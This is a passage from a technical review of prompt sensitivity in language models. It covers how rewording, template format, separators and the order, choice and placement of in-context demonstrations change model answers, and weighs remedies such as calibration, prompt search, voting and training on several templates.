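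Evidence from medicine, where a changed answer could do harm, is weaker. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, tested GPT-3.5 and four other older models on reworded versions of 100 medical exam questions. In one example, a model recognised a chronic lung disease in the original question but diagnosed fluid in the lungs after the sentence structure changed. The main results do not show how often this happened, because they report text similarity and the share of valid replies instead of diagnostic accuracy. For GPT-3.5, the share of valid replies fell from 99.2% to 96.1% after word changes and to 94.2% after structural changes. Some word replacements also changed the meaning, such as replacing "auscultation" (listening to the sounds of the body) with "stethoscope".

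In 2022, Webson and Pavlick tested whether models react to differences in prompts that should matter. According to Su and colleagues, models could keep performing well even when the instructions were nonsensical, which suggested that they relied on statistical patterns and not on what the instructions meant. The newer studies discussed above do not settle whether this still holds, because they all tested differences that should not matter and tried to keep the meaning constant.

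One result suggests that the content of an instruction now matters. Su and colleagues added a line to the prompt announcing multiple-choice questions with answers and naming the character that separated them. Averaged over all 30 characters, the larger Llama model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 52.2% to 77.8%. But they did not test a line that named the wrong character, so the gain may have come from having any introduction, whatever it said.

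### From different tokens to a different answer

Two prompts with the same meaning are still different sequences of tokens, and a transformer has no separate step that reduces them to that meaning. They produce different keys and values at each layer, and so usually a different vector at the last position, from which the model computes the next token. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to predict the next token in each text, and that objective doesn't require two paraphrases to give the same prediction.

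Liu and Chu try to turn this into a mathematical explanation. They pick a layer and treat the rest of the model as a function. Its input is the internal state h, the vector that the layer produces at the last position, and its output is the log-probability of the correct answer y. Let h₀ and h₁ be the states for two prompts with the same meaning. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the function near h₀ by a straight line:

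log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) = g · (h₁ − h₀) + remainder

Here π is the model's probability and g is the gradient at h₀, which gives the direction in which the log-probability rises fastest and how steeply it rises. If the two states are close, the remainder is small and Liu and Chu drop it. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a dot product can never exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, then gives

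|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The change in log-probability is thus at most the length of the gradient times the distance between the two states. If either factor were close to zero, the two prompts would give nearly the same probability.

Liu and Chu then measured the gradient and the distance at each layer of 11 models with at most 4 billion weights, using 12 templates and 500 questions from each of several datasets. In Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, on ARC-Challenge, the gradient shrank towards the later layers, but the distance grew from near 0 to about 70. Their product increased with depth in every model.

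For contrast, they trained an image classifier and found that images of the same class moved closer together over the first three of its four stages. They argue that language models push equivalent prompts apart instead of grouping them, so the bound never becomes small enough to guarantee equal answers. They conjecture that without such grouping, a model has to learn each phrasing separately during training and may learn some better than others.

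They also compared how far different kinds of change moved the internal state. Typing errors usually moved it furthest, followed by errors in spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by synonyms. They argue that this is because a typing error can break a familiar word into different tokens, while a synonym leaves most of the prompt's tokens unchanged. Moving the final instruction to the start of the prompt also had a larger effect than adding a word to it. These comparisons measure how far the state moved, not how often the answer changed.

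### Problems with the bound

A large upper bound permits a large change but does not show that one occurs. The linear approximation itself makes this clear, since it can also be written as

change ≈ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the gradient and the difference between the states. Suppose the gradient has length 0.1 and the distance is 70. The bound is then 7, which would allow the probability to change by a factor of about 1,100. But if the difference is perpendicular to the gradient, the predicted change is zero. In a space of 3,000 dimensions, roughly the size of this Llama model's states, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The predicted change would then be 0.14, or a factor of 1.15. Differences between prompts are not random directions, so the true figure may be higher, but the bound contains no information about the angle.

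The approximation is also doubtful at such distances. A Taylor expansion is reliable close to its starting point. Liu and Chu drop the remainder by assuming that equivalent prompts have nearby states, but their main finding is that these states end up far apart. Without the remainder, the inequality does not guarantee a limit on what the model does. Liu and Chu acknowledge that a linear approximation may introduce errors and propose adding higher-order terms in later work.

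The comparison with the image classifier has a different weakness. Liu and Chu scaled every image vector to length 1, so no distance could exceed 2. A distance of 70 shows that they did not do this for the language models. Each transformer layer adds its result to the vector it receives, and these vectors tend to get longer with depth. Two states could therefore move farther apart while still pointing in similar directions. Distances between scaled vectors would show whether the model separates equivalent prompts or whether all distances just grow with depth.

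The templates also complicate the results. Some of the 12 end with "Answer:", while others stop after the last option. A letter is a natural next token after "Answer:" but less so after the last option, where a model might begin a sentence or a new line. Part of the measured change in log-probability therefore reflects the form of the reply rather than the choice between options. The same problem affects another finding, that the template explains more of the variation in the model's raw output scores than the question does. A template could lower the scores of all four letters equally without changing which one scores highest.

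Liu and Chu connect the bound to answers by comparing it with PromptSensiScore. Within each model family, a higher average bound went with a higher score. But the 11 models are split among four families, so each trend rests on only two or three models. Llama 3.2 has only two, and a line can always be fitted through two points. The largest model has 4 billion parameters, so the study did not test whether the pattern continues in the much larger models most people use.

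### Copying one prompt's state into another

Liu and Chu's steering experiment avoids both the bound and the linear approximation. They ran prompt A up to a chosen layer, replaced its internal state with prompt B's state at the same layer, and ran the remaining layers. The replacement sets the distance between the two states at that layer to zero. They compared the resulting log-probability of the correct answer with its log-probability in an ordinary run of prompt B.

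In Qwen1.5 with 4 billion weights, the average difference in log probability on ARC-Challenge was 2.49 without the replacement. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the layers reduced it to 1.66, replacing it halfway through reduced it to 1.06, and replacing it at three quarters reduced it to 0.73. The typical gap in probability therefore fell from a factor of about 12 to about 2. All 11 models showed the same pattern on all four multiple-choice tests.

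This shows that differences between internal states affect the output, and that more of the effect passes through the last position's state in later layers. However, some reduction in the gap between outputs was inevitable, because copying B's state into A's run makes the rest of the computation more like B's, whatever caused the difference. Copying it after the last layer would remove the gap completely. The experiment does not show that the growing distance between states across layers makes models sensitive, or that bringing two states somewhat closer would help.

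The remaining differences are also evidence against the bound. When the distance is zero, the inequality predicts no difference in log-probability, but two thirds of the original difference remained after the replacement at a quarter of the depth. This is probably because later layers still use the earlier positions of prompt A, whose keys and values differ from B's, while the bound treats the last position's state as the only input.

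A training experiment by Sadrieh comes closer to testing whether more similar internal states make a model more robust. It uses contrastive training, which rewards a model for making its internal states more alike for two phrasings of one example than for two different examples. Applying the reward at the last token of the prompt, instead of at the end of the answer as is usual, raised this difference in similarity from 0.21 to 0.61 in one of the two models tested and from 0.08 to 0.61 in the other. The answers did not become more consistent, and their quality was almost unchanged in one model and fell by 4.4 points in the other.

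The result makes distance alone a less convincing explanation. Two states can be similar overall and still differ in the few directions that determine the model's answer. But the result does not refute Liu and Chu, because the measure compares directions in the final layer and also improves when different examples move apart.

Su and colleagues looked for a more specific mechanism in a task where the model must find a key in a list and return its value. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model scored between 0% and 95%, depending on the separator. Replacing the spaces between entries with line breaks raised the importance of the correct key relative to the other keys by 25%. They describe this as steering attention, but their method removes tokens and records how the output changes, rather than measuring attention weights directly. The results do support the plausible explanation that, in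 this task, a clear separator helps the model tell where one entry ends and the next begins.

### Remedies that leave the weights alone

The easiest remedy is to use a common format and describe it in the prompt. Su and colleagues recommend using a line break or an exclamation mark as the separator and naming it in the prompt. On MMLU, naming the separator raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5 from 49.7% to 63.9% and that of the two Llama models by about 3 points.

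The added line raised the average score, which the researchers call an improvement in robustness, but it helped some separators far more than others and did not consistently narrow the gap between them. On MMLU, the gap between the best and worst separator stayed almost the same, at 17.5 points for the smaller Llama model and 16.5 for the larger one. On CommonsenseQA, it shrank from 40.0 to 17.9 points for the larger model but widened from 29.1 to 46.4 for the smaller one.

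Prompt search tries many prompts on sample questions and keeps the one that scores best, so it needs a way to propose new candidates. Among the methods Sadrieh reviews, COPLE replaces words one at a time, according to their influence on a batch of sample tasks. ZOPO builds a statistical model of how prompts perform so that it needs fewer trials. BATprompt perturbs the input and has a language model revise the prompt to withstand the changes.

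A model can also learn to rewrite instructions. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, Wahle (2025) trained models on separate types of paraphrase, the specific changes that turn one wording into another. When these models reworded instructions, performance improved by an average of 6.4% in writing titles, 6.0% in completing texts and 6.3% in summarising. These gains are useful but far below the extremes that FormatSpread found.

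Developers have to repeat the search for each new task, and often for each new model. It also chooses one prompt for all questions, although different questions may need different ones. Sadrieh measures how much this matters with the interaction fraction:

interaction fraction = 1 − (gap between templates in average score) / (average gap between templates on single questions)

Each gap is the difference between the best template and the worst. If one template is always best and another always worst, the two gaps are equal and the fraction is 0. In the earlier example of four questions, where every template scored 50% but got different questions right, the fraction is 1.

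Across four models and 11 test sets, an average of 54% of the variation on single questions came from the combination of phrasing and example, which no fixed choice of prompt could remove. The share ranged from 15% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, to more than 70% on some tests of logical inference and word meaning. On HellaSwag, a few templates did badly throughout.

Some of this interaction may come from guessing. If a model has no stable answer to a question, small changes in wording can change its answer, which raises the fraction. That would fit the especially high average for the smallest model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights, which was 65.6%, compared with 40.5% for the version with 8 billion.

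A more direct way to deal with the interaction is to run each question under several phrasings of the prompt and combine the answers, for example by majority vote. Suppose each of five phrasings gives the right answer with probability 0.7, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability 0.84. If each phrasing is right with probability only 0.4 and the wrong answers are all the same, the majority is right with probability 0.32. Voting makes answers more consistent, but it improves accuracy only where most phrasings already work. In practice, errors overlap, so the gain is smaller than this calculation suggests.

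*Ask Me Anything* (Arora and colleagues, 2022), which Sadrieh also reviews, turns each input into several questions. It combines the answers with a method that, unlike a simple vote, accounts for some prompts being less reliable than others. The combination could outperform a single carefully written prompt. A related method, self-consistency, samples several lines of reasoning from one prompt and takes the most common answer. This reduces the randomness of sampling but not the effect of the prompt's wording.

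Averaging over five phrasings takes about five times the computation for every question. Prompt search does most of its computation before the system is put into use. Calibration, which corrects the model's label probabilities, takes less computation but applies mainly to tasks with fixed labels. All of these methods leave the model itself as sensitive as before, so the problem returns when the developer stops using them.

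### Training on several phrasings

Training can instead make the model less sensitive, without any extra computation per question afterwards. The simplest way is to show it each training example in several templates. Sadrieh tested this and several more elaborate methods on two Llama models and two Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The training data covered 48 datasets, with human-written templates for each. The 11 test datasets contained other kinds of task, so they measured whether robustness carried over to unfamiliar tasks and phrasings. Sadrieh tuned all the weights of the two small models and used LoRA for the two with 8 billion.

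| Method | How it uses the phrasings | Result on the unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Single template | One phrasing per dataset | Usually the lowest scores, with large differences between phrasings |
| All shuffled | All phrasings in random order | Highest average score among the first four methods listed here in three of the four models, but little gain in consistency |
| One at a time | One phrasing in each batch of examples | Highest average score among the same four methods in the smaller Llama model, otherwise similar to shuffling or worse |
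| All in one batch | Every phrasing of an example in the same batch | The weakest of the methods that only rearrange several phrasings |
| Consistency penalty (PPCL) | Penalises different output probabilities for equivalent prompts | Best in the larger Llama model, poor in both Qwen models |
| Contrastive training (CoIN) | Makes the internal states of equivalent prompts more alike | Fairly steady, but simpler methods usually did as well or better |
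| Gradient merging (Prompt-TIES, Prompt-DARE) | Resolves conflicts between the phrasings' updates | Most consistent answers in the two fully tuned models |

In the Llama models, the consistency penalty made the output probabilities more alike for phrasings and tasks from the training data, but this advantage disappeared for new phrasings and tasks.

Gradient merging is motivated by what happens when one training step includes all phrasings of an example. Each phrasing produces its own gradient, which indicates whether to raise or lower each weight and by how much. Standard training averages these gradients. In the smaller Llama model, the gradients from at least two phrasings had opposite signs for 57% of the weights, and averaging cancelled about a fifth of the gradients' length.

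The 57% figure makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because a weight counts as conflicted even if only one phrasing pushes it in the opposite direction from the rest. If the directions for five phrasings were random, about 94% of the weights would show a conflict. The gradients agreed considerably, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54. The lost fifth is more informative because it measures how much the disagreement weakens the update.

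Prompt-TIES resolves the conflicts in three steps. It first sets the smallest 20% of the values in each gradient to zero. Then, for each weight, it adds up the remaining values and uses the sign of the total as the direction of the update. Finally, it averages only the values with that sign. If three phrasings give +0.6, +0.3 and −0.3 for a weight, a plain average is +0.2. Prompt-TIES discards the negative value and uses +0.45. In the first step, Prompt-DARE instead drops 20% of the values at random and scales up the rest.

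In the two fully tuned models, both methods roughly halved the variance of a question's scores across templates. The lowest variances were about 0.06, compared with 0.09 for a question answered correctly under nine templates out of ten. Gradient merging also gave the highest average score in the small Qwen model, but it reduced accuracy somewhat in the small Llama model. The advantage disappeared in the two larger models, where Sadrieh used LoRA. Sadrieh suspects that merging LoRA's small matrices value by value works poorly because they do not share a common set of coordinates.

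The halved variance is meaningful only alongside the accuracy. Sadrieh counts only questions that the model gets right under at least one template, so that a model gains no credit for always being wrong. But a question that the model sometimes got right before training and always gets wrong afterwards drops out of the calculation, which can lower the average variance. Sadrieh examined six difficult questions by hand. Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under every template for four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong. Considering both variance and accuracy, the small Qwen model is the clearer success of the two.

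Gradient merging also did little for templates that consistently work badly. Across all the training methods, the gap between the best and worst template was still 34% to 57% of a model's average score. Using every template for every example multiplies the number of training steps by the number of templates, about five per dataset here, and gradient merging must also store a separate gradient for each template. Training on several templates also requires access to the model's weights.

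Reducing prompt sensitivity requires less when the task is known in advance. Meng and colleagues used LoRA to train models to label table columns, showing each column under several prompt templates. Performance stayed stable across phrasings, and a third of the training data was enough to match a model trained on all of it with one template. In their tests, full tuning with a single template did not remove the sensitivity.

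Su and colleagues had a less encouraging result when they varied the separator during LoRA training of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. The model's MMLU accuracy then varied by 2.2 points across the 30 characters, compared with 1.2 points after ordinary training on the same data. That 1.2-point range left little room for improvement. They do not report the range before training, so it is unclear whether ordinary training had removed the sensitivity or the model had never been very sensitive to separators.

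## Which demonstrations are shown, and in what order

Reordering the demonstrations in a prompt can change the model's answer, even though every word, label and separator stays the same. In GPT-3, reordering could reduce classification accuracy from good to little better than guessing. Newer models are much less sensitive to order on average, although individual answers still change. Replacing the demonstrations with different ones affects answers about as much as reordering them.

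### How order changes what the query reads

Because of the causal mask, a model processes each demonstration without access to later ones. The query comes last, so it can attend to every demonstration whatever their order, but the demonstrations' keys and values depend on that order.

Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, measured how much these internal states differ. They moved one demonstration from the first position towards the last, one position at a time, while keeping the others in order. They then compared the final state of one token in the moved demonstration across positions. In Llama 2 Chat 7B, the similarity fell as low as 0.55, and the first position differed most from the rest. In Flan-T5-XL, whose encoder reads the whole prompt without a causal mask, the similarity typically stayed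 above 0.90.

They then gave each test question ten demonstrations in 20 random orders. For the questions that a model got right by majority vote over the orders, the table shows the share that it got wrong under at least one order. SST-5 is a sentiment test with five labels.

| Model | Causal mask over the prompt | SST-5 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | No | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | No | 6.7% | 11.1% |
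| Flan-UL2 | No | 10.1% | 9.8% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion weights | Yes | 55.7% | 23.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 13 billion | Yes | 58.4% | 19.5% |
| Vicuna, 13 billion | Yes | 54.1% | 18.3% |

The gap on SST-5 is wide, but the models with and without a mask also differ in their training. Flan-T5-XXL's majority-vote accuracy is only 36.4%, against 48.3% for the larger Llama model, and its low figure could come from favouring one or two labels under every order. MMLU allows a fairer comparison because the same two models are almost equally accurate there (53.0% and 53.2%). Order affected 19.5% of the Llama model's questions and 11.1% of Flan-T5-XXL's. The mask may well explain the difference, but it cannot explain Flan-T5-XXL's 11.1%. One possible cause is distance, since a new order also changes how far each demonstration is from the query.

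Xiang and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect with LoRA training. One part trains the model to represent an early demonstration the way the original model does when that demonstration comes last and its representation can draw on all the others. In the smaller Llama model on SST-5, this cut the share of order-dependent questions from 56.6% to 27.1%. Adding a penalty for differences between the final states under different orders lowered the share to 15.9%, and majority-vote accuracy rose from 50.1% to 51.8%.

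The drop to 27.1% supports the explanation based on the mask, because that part of the training targets the demonstrations' states rather than the answer. The improvement also held with new demonstrations and with 4, 20 or 50 of them. However, each test used the dataset the model had trained on, so the results do not show whether the improvement carries over to other tasks.

### The early findings with GPT-3

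Zhao and colleagues gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and tried them in every order. Changing the order alone could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. With only two demonstrations, accuracy was 88.5% when the negative review came first and 51.3% when the positive one did.

They attributed these swings to three biases. One is majority-label bias, a preference for answers that are frequent in the prompt. It can make one demonstration worse than none, because the model tends to repeat the only label it has been shown. On DBPedia, a test with 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0% without demonstrations to 25.9% with one.

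Demonstration order matters because of recency bias, a preference for answers near the end of the prompt. Two positive reviews followed by two negative ones led GPT-3 to favour "Negative" heavily. Recency could also outweigh the majority label. With one prompt containing three positive demonstrations followed by one negative, nearly 90% of the predictions were negative. On a test of factual knowledge with four demonstrations, GPT-3 overpredicted the answers from the first two by about 8 percentage points each, the third by 14.3 points and the fourth by 16.1.

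Common-token bias is a preference for words frequent in the training data. GPT-3 chose the DBPedia label "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the test contained equal numbers of both. This bias matters more for choosing label names than for ordering demonstrations.

Lu and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, ranging from 0.1 to 175 billion parameters, with four example film reviews in all 24 possible orders. Some orders gave about 50% accuracy, while others gave more than 85%, comparable to a model trained on the full dataset. The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy varied much less on film reviews, but it still varied when the task was to classify sentences as subjective or objective.

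The orders that worked well differed between models. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next size down. Across the 24 orders, the rank correlation between the scores of the 2.7-billion and 175-billion versions of GPT-3 was 0.05, so an order's score on one model barely predicted its score on the other. Lu and colleagues also compared the six possible patterns of two positive and two negative labels and found none that worked well across models. If every model simply favoured the latest label, the same patterns should have worked well for all of them. Recency bias therefore describes the GPT-3 model that Zhao and colleagues examined better than it describes language models in general.

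### Contextual calibration

The biases mostly shifted GPT-3's probabilities in one direction, and the model still largely separated positive reviews from negative ones. With one of Zhao and colleagues' prompts, GPT-3 gave too many reviews a probability above 0.5 of being positive. Raising the cutoff to 0.68 would have made it 94% accurate. But finding that cutoff by trial needs labelled examples, which are scarce when people use few-shot prompting.

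Contextual calibration estimates the shift without them. The developer keeps the instruction and demonstrations, replaces the query with an input that has no content, such as "N/A", and records the label probabilities. For a real query, the method then divides each label's probability by the recorded one:

score(y) = P(y | prompt with the real input) / P(y | prompt with the empty input)

The label with the highest score becomes the prediction. Suppose the model gives the following probabilities.

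| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Empty input | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Real review | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Score after division | 0.875 | 1.5 |

Without calibration, the prediction is positive. But the prompt alone gives "Positive" a probability of 0.8, and the real review lowers it, so the review counts as evidence for a negative label. Calibration changes the prediction to negative. With two labels, the division is equivalent to raising the cutoff for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.8.

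To calibrate the model, Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three inputs with no content: "N/A", a blank, and the placeholder that some models use for a hidden word. With four demonstrations, calibration raised the largest GPT-3's average accuracy on AG News, a test of sorting news by topic, from 61.0% to 85.9%. It also reduced the standard deviation across five random sets of demonstrations from 10.9 to 1.3 points. On film reviews, where accuracy was already high, it rose only from 93.6% to 94.3%. On a test of classifying questions, calibration made the 2.7-billion-parameter version more accurate but increased its standard deviation from 11.5 to 13.2 points.

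Accuracy also depends on the choice of empty input used for calibration. On film reviews with one demonstration, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with "the" as the empty input and 79.4% with "the man." All the alternatives tested helped, but by very different amounts. A later variant uses random words from the task's own texts. According to *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, both versions can fail on classification tasks with several sentences if they estimate the bias inaccurately.

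Calibration also leaves much of the order effect in place. When Lu and colleagues applied it to the largest GPT-2 with two demonstrations, accuracy rose a great deal but still varied widely between orders. This is expected because calibration applies one correction to all queries under a given prompt. If a new order raises the probability of "Positive" for some negative reviews and lowers it for some positive ones, no single cutoff can correct both errors. Calibration also requires the label probabilities, which many commercial services withhold.

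### Whether the labels need to be right

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested how much models learn from the labels in demonstrations by replacing the correct labels in 16 demonstrations with random ones. The tests covered six models with 774 million to 175 billion weights, each with two scoring methods, and up to 26 datasets. Demonstrations with correct labels usually beat having none, but random labels were nearly as good. They lowered accuracy, or a related score, by 0 to 5 percentage points compared with correct labels, with an average drop of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

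Other features of the demonstrations mattered more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups Min and colleagues tried. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. They concluded that demonstrations mainly show the model the kind of text it will be given, the possible labels and the format of the answer.

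In a task with two labels, a random label is right half the time, so random labelling leaves part of the pattern intact. Min and colleagues therefore also tested demonstrations in which every label was wrong. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did better than without demonstrations. On multiple choice, it kept 97% of the gain from demonstrations.

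Later work limits this conclusion. In Min and colleagues' main tests, the labels had their ordinary meanings, so a model that recognised the task could often find the right one without learning it from the demonstrations. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, used invented labels such as "foo" and "bar", so only the demonstrations could show which label went with, say, a complaint about a restaurant. Accuracy rose from about 20% with one demonstration per class to 96% with six. When they swapped the two labels throughout the demonstrations, the preferred answer switched too, which shows that these models, with 3 to 4 billion weights, used the pairing of inputs and labels.

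Gao and Gao also tested demonstrations that swapped the usual meanings of ordinary label words. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion weights, showed no preference for the demonstrated label. The model with 8 billion weights typically gave it about three times the probability of the alternative. This agrees with the finding by Wei and colleagues (2023) that larger models follow swapped labels more readily. Even in the 8-billion model, the preference was far weaker than with normal labels, where the right answer was typically hundreds of times as probable as the wrong one. Mislabelled demonstrations may therefore do little harm in a small model that can already do the task, but more in a larger model or in a task with unfamiliar labels.

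### Order and selection in newer models

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of reordering demonstrations and replacing them. They tested 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, and GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model. For each dataset, they drew ten sets of demonstrations, arranged each set in ten orders, and measured accuracy on 500 questions. Classification prompts had two demonstrations per label, or 8 to 28 in total, and mathematics prompts had eight.

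Let aᵢⱼ be the accuracy with set i in order j. The two measures are

order sensitivity = average over i of SDⱼ(aᵢⱼ)

selection sensitivity = average over j of SDᵢ(aᵢⱼ)

where SDⱼ is the standard deviation across the ten orders of one set, and SDᵢ is the standard deviation across the ten sets in one order. To give "the same order" a meaning for different sets, they first sorted each set alphabetically, by label and then by text in the classification tasks, and applied the same rearrangement to all ten.

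Averaged over all models and datasets, the standard deviation was 1.97 percentage points from order and 2.25 from selection. The next table gives the averages for each dataset in percentage points. The two NYT datasets involve classifying newspaper articles by topic or location, and GSM8K and MATH contain math problems.

| Dataset | Order | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| DBPedia | 2.7 | 3.1 |
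| MMLU | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| NYT Locations | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| NYT Topics | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| GSM8K | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| MATH | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Selection appears to matter clearly more than order on the mathematics problems, but the selection figure also includes the effect of order. Alphabetical order is unrelated to a problem's content, so applying the same rearrangement to a new set of problems in effect produces a new random order. Subtracting the variances roughly corrects for this. For GSM8K, √(2.2² − 1.4²) gives about 1.7 points for the choice of demonstrations alone, compared with 1.4 for their order. Li and colleagues' case for taking order seriously is therefore somewhat stronger than their own figures suggest.

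Larger models were often less sensitive to order, but not always. GPT-5-nano was among the more sensitive models, with an average variation of 2.3 points, mostly because of DBPedia (6.1) and AG News (3.8). The largest variation on a single dataset was 8.8 points, for Llama 3.1 8B on DBPedia. That model averaged only 32.6% on DBPedia, while a 3B Llama model averaged 77.9%, so a problem with its answer format may have inflated the variation.

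### Why two points and forty points can both be right

The two-point deviation can't be compared directly with GPT-3's swing from 54.3% to 93.4%. The swing is the gap between the best and worst orders in an extreme case, whereas the two-point figure is a standard deviation averaged over many models and tasks. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 24 orders lie about four standard deviations apart, so a two-point deviation would correspond to a gap of about eight points, still only a fifth of the GPT-3 swing.

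Both studies used AG News, so their results on it can be compared more closely. Lu and colleagues found deviations of 7.3 points for the largest GPT-2, 4.8 for GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights and 1.7 for GPT-3 with 175 billion. Li and colleagues found deviations ranging from 0.7 for Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights to 5.9 for a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion. The prompts differed between the studies, and the older deviations may also include differences between sets of demonstrations. The comparison suggests that order sensitivity has declined, but also that the largest GPT-3 was already fairly stable on some tasks and that some recent small models are not.

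As with templates, averages don't show changes in individual answers. In the film-review tests by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, reordering the demonstrations changed at least 8.5% of predictions in every model.

Gao and Gao found a mechanism that could produce both stable averages and unstable answers. Each transformer layer runs many attention operations, called heads, in parallel. In the models they studied, about 90 heads look up the labels of demonstrations that resemble the query. In Qwen3 with 4 billion weights, these heads give more attention to later demonstrations. The last demonstration's attention score is 0.5 to 0.85 higher than the first's, enough to multiply the attention weight by roughly 1.6 to 2.3. About two dozen other heads make the model less likely to predict whichever label came last. When Gao and Gao disabled these heads, the model preferred the most recent label.

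With both groups active, reordering 12 demonstrations left the model's average preference for the right label unchanged, but in half of the prompts it changed the ratio between the two labels' probabilities by a factor of more than 2.7. The opposing heads cancel the recency bias on average, but not in each prompt. Whether the same balance exists in much larger models is unknown. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026), discussed in a later section, reports that with many more demonstrations, order matters less in classification but can remain a problem in reasoning tasks.

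### Searching for a good order

A developer can try several orders and keep the best. Lu and colleagues designed a way to do this without additional labelled examples. The model first writes new inputs in the style of the demonstrations, and then labels them under each candidate order. Since bad orders typically lead the model to give nearly everything the same label, the method prefers orders that produce a balanced mix. It measures the balance by entropy,

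E = −Σ pᵥ log pᵥ

where pᵥ is the share of the new inputs that receive label v. With two labels, an even split gives 0.69 and a split of 95% to 5% gives 0.20. Using the four highest-scoring orders out of 24 improved results by an average of 13% in relative terms over 11 classification tasks. For the second-largest GPT-2 on film reviews, accuracy rose from 74.5% to 84.8%. The largest GPT-3 stayed at 93.9%.

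The method assumes that a balanced mix of labels indicates a good order. It could therefore favour the wrong order in a fraud filter, where nearly every case should get the same label. It also needs a fixed list of labels, a restriction that *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) notes for later reordering methods in general.

Li and colleagues instead chose an order using labelled development questions, a method that also works for free-form answers. They tried up to 128 random orders on 1,000 of these questions and tested the best order on new ones. In classification, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach 98% of the accuracy of the best order in the sample. In the generation tasks, which include the mathematics problems, trying 64 to 100 orders reached 95%. Using about 250 development questions gave nearly the same results as using 1,000.

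These percentages make the search look more effective than it is. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights scored 58.9% under an average order, 61.3% under the order chosen on development questions and 62.5% under the best order in the sample. The average order's score was already 94% of the best, and the search gained 2.4 of a possible 3.6 points. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, it gained 1.1 of 3.8. The best order's score is also partly luck, because Li and colleagues chose that order using the test results. Trying 64 orders on 250 questions takes 16,000 model runs, a lot of computation for a gain of one or two points.

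The orders they found also did not transfer between tasks. Nine models averaged 14.8% on MATH under random orders, 18.8% under the best order found for MATH, and 14.5% under the best order found for GSM8K. On GSM8K, the best order for MATH gave 40.0%, the same as a random order. This is to be expected, because the two tasks used different problems, and only the rearrangement of eight alphabetically sorted problems carried over. A developer who replaces the demonstrations will probably have to repeat the search.

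### Moving the whole block of demonstrations

Demonstrations can also appear in different parts of the prompt while staying together in the same order. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou placed the same five demonstrations at the start or end of the system prompt, or at the start or end of the user's message. Only the last of these positions comes after the query. They tested ten open models with up to 72 billion parameters on eight tasks.

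Average accuracy on MMLU was between 68.7% and 69.5% when the demonstrations were in any of the three positions before the query, and 45.2% when they came after it. The differences among the three earlier positions were not statistically significant. Across all the tasks, Cobbina and Zhou found that early positions did best on average, but no position was best for every model and task, so they advise users to test the placement.

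Part of the 45.2% may reflect the format of the replies. Without demonstrations, the same models averaged 33.6%. Guessing gives 25%, so this is implausibly low for a group that includes models with 70 billion parameters, and many replies probably did not have the format that the scoring expected. A prompt that ends with a completed demonstration may also lead a model to write another demonstration instead of answering the query.

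The results on other tasks are less uniform. On GSM8K, moving the demonstrations from the start of the system prompt to after the query raised the share of answers that improved from 21.5% to 88% for Llama 3 70B, but lowered it from 42% to 11% for the 3B version. On summarization, the same kind of move behind the query changed nearly every output. This is weaker evidence of instability, because the researchers counted an output as changed whenever its word overlap with a reference summary moved by more than 0.05, which can happen when only the phrasing differs.

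The causal mask may explain why demonstrations work badly after the query, because the model processes the query's tokens before it reaches any demonstration. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested the effect of order with a reading passage instead of demonstrations. They gave 21 causal models with 0.5 to 9 billion weights a passage, a question and four answer options. Accuracy averaged 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with it last, about the same as with no passage. The gap was 14.7 points in these models, 2.3 in models with a separate decoder and an encoder that has no causal mask, and nearly zero in models that consist only of such an encoder.

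Because the models without a mask also differ in other ways, Ok and Lee intervened in the causal models directly. With the passage first, they blocked attention from the options to the passage, and accuracy fell to 42.5%. With the passage last, they replaced the options' internal states with those from the passage-first arrangement, and accuracy rose by 6.0 points. Both results show that the options' access to the passage matters. But blocking attention lowered accuracy well below the 54.5% reached with the passage last, so it probably also impaired the models in some other way.

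Moving the passage to the end lowered the score by 22.4 points when the right answer was option A, but by only 9.9 when it was option D. The mask doesn't explain this difference, because it prevents all four options from attending to a passage that follows them. A preference for the most recent option could explain it.

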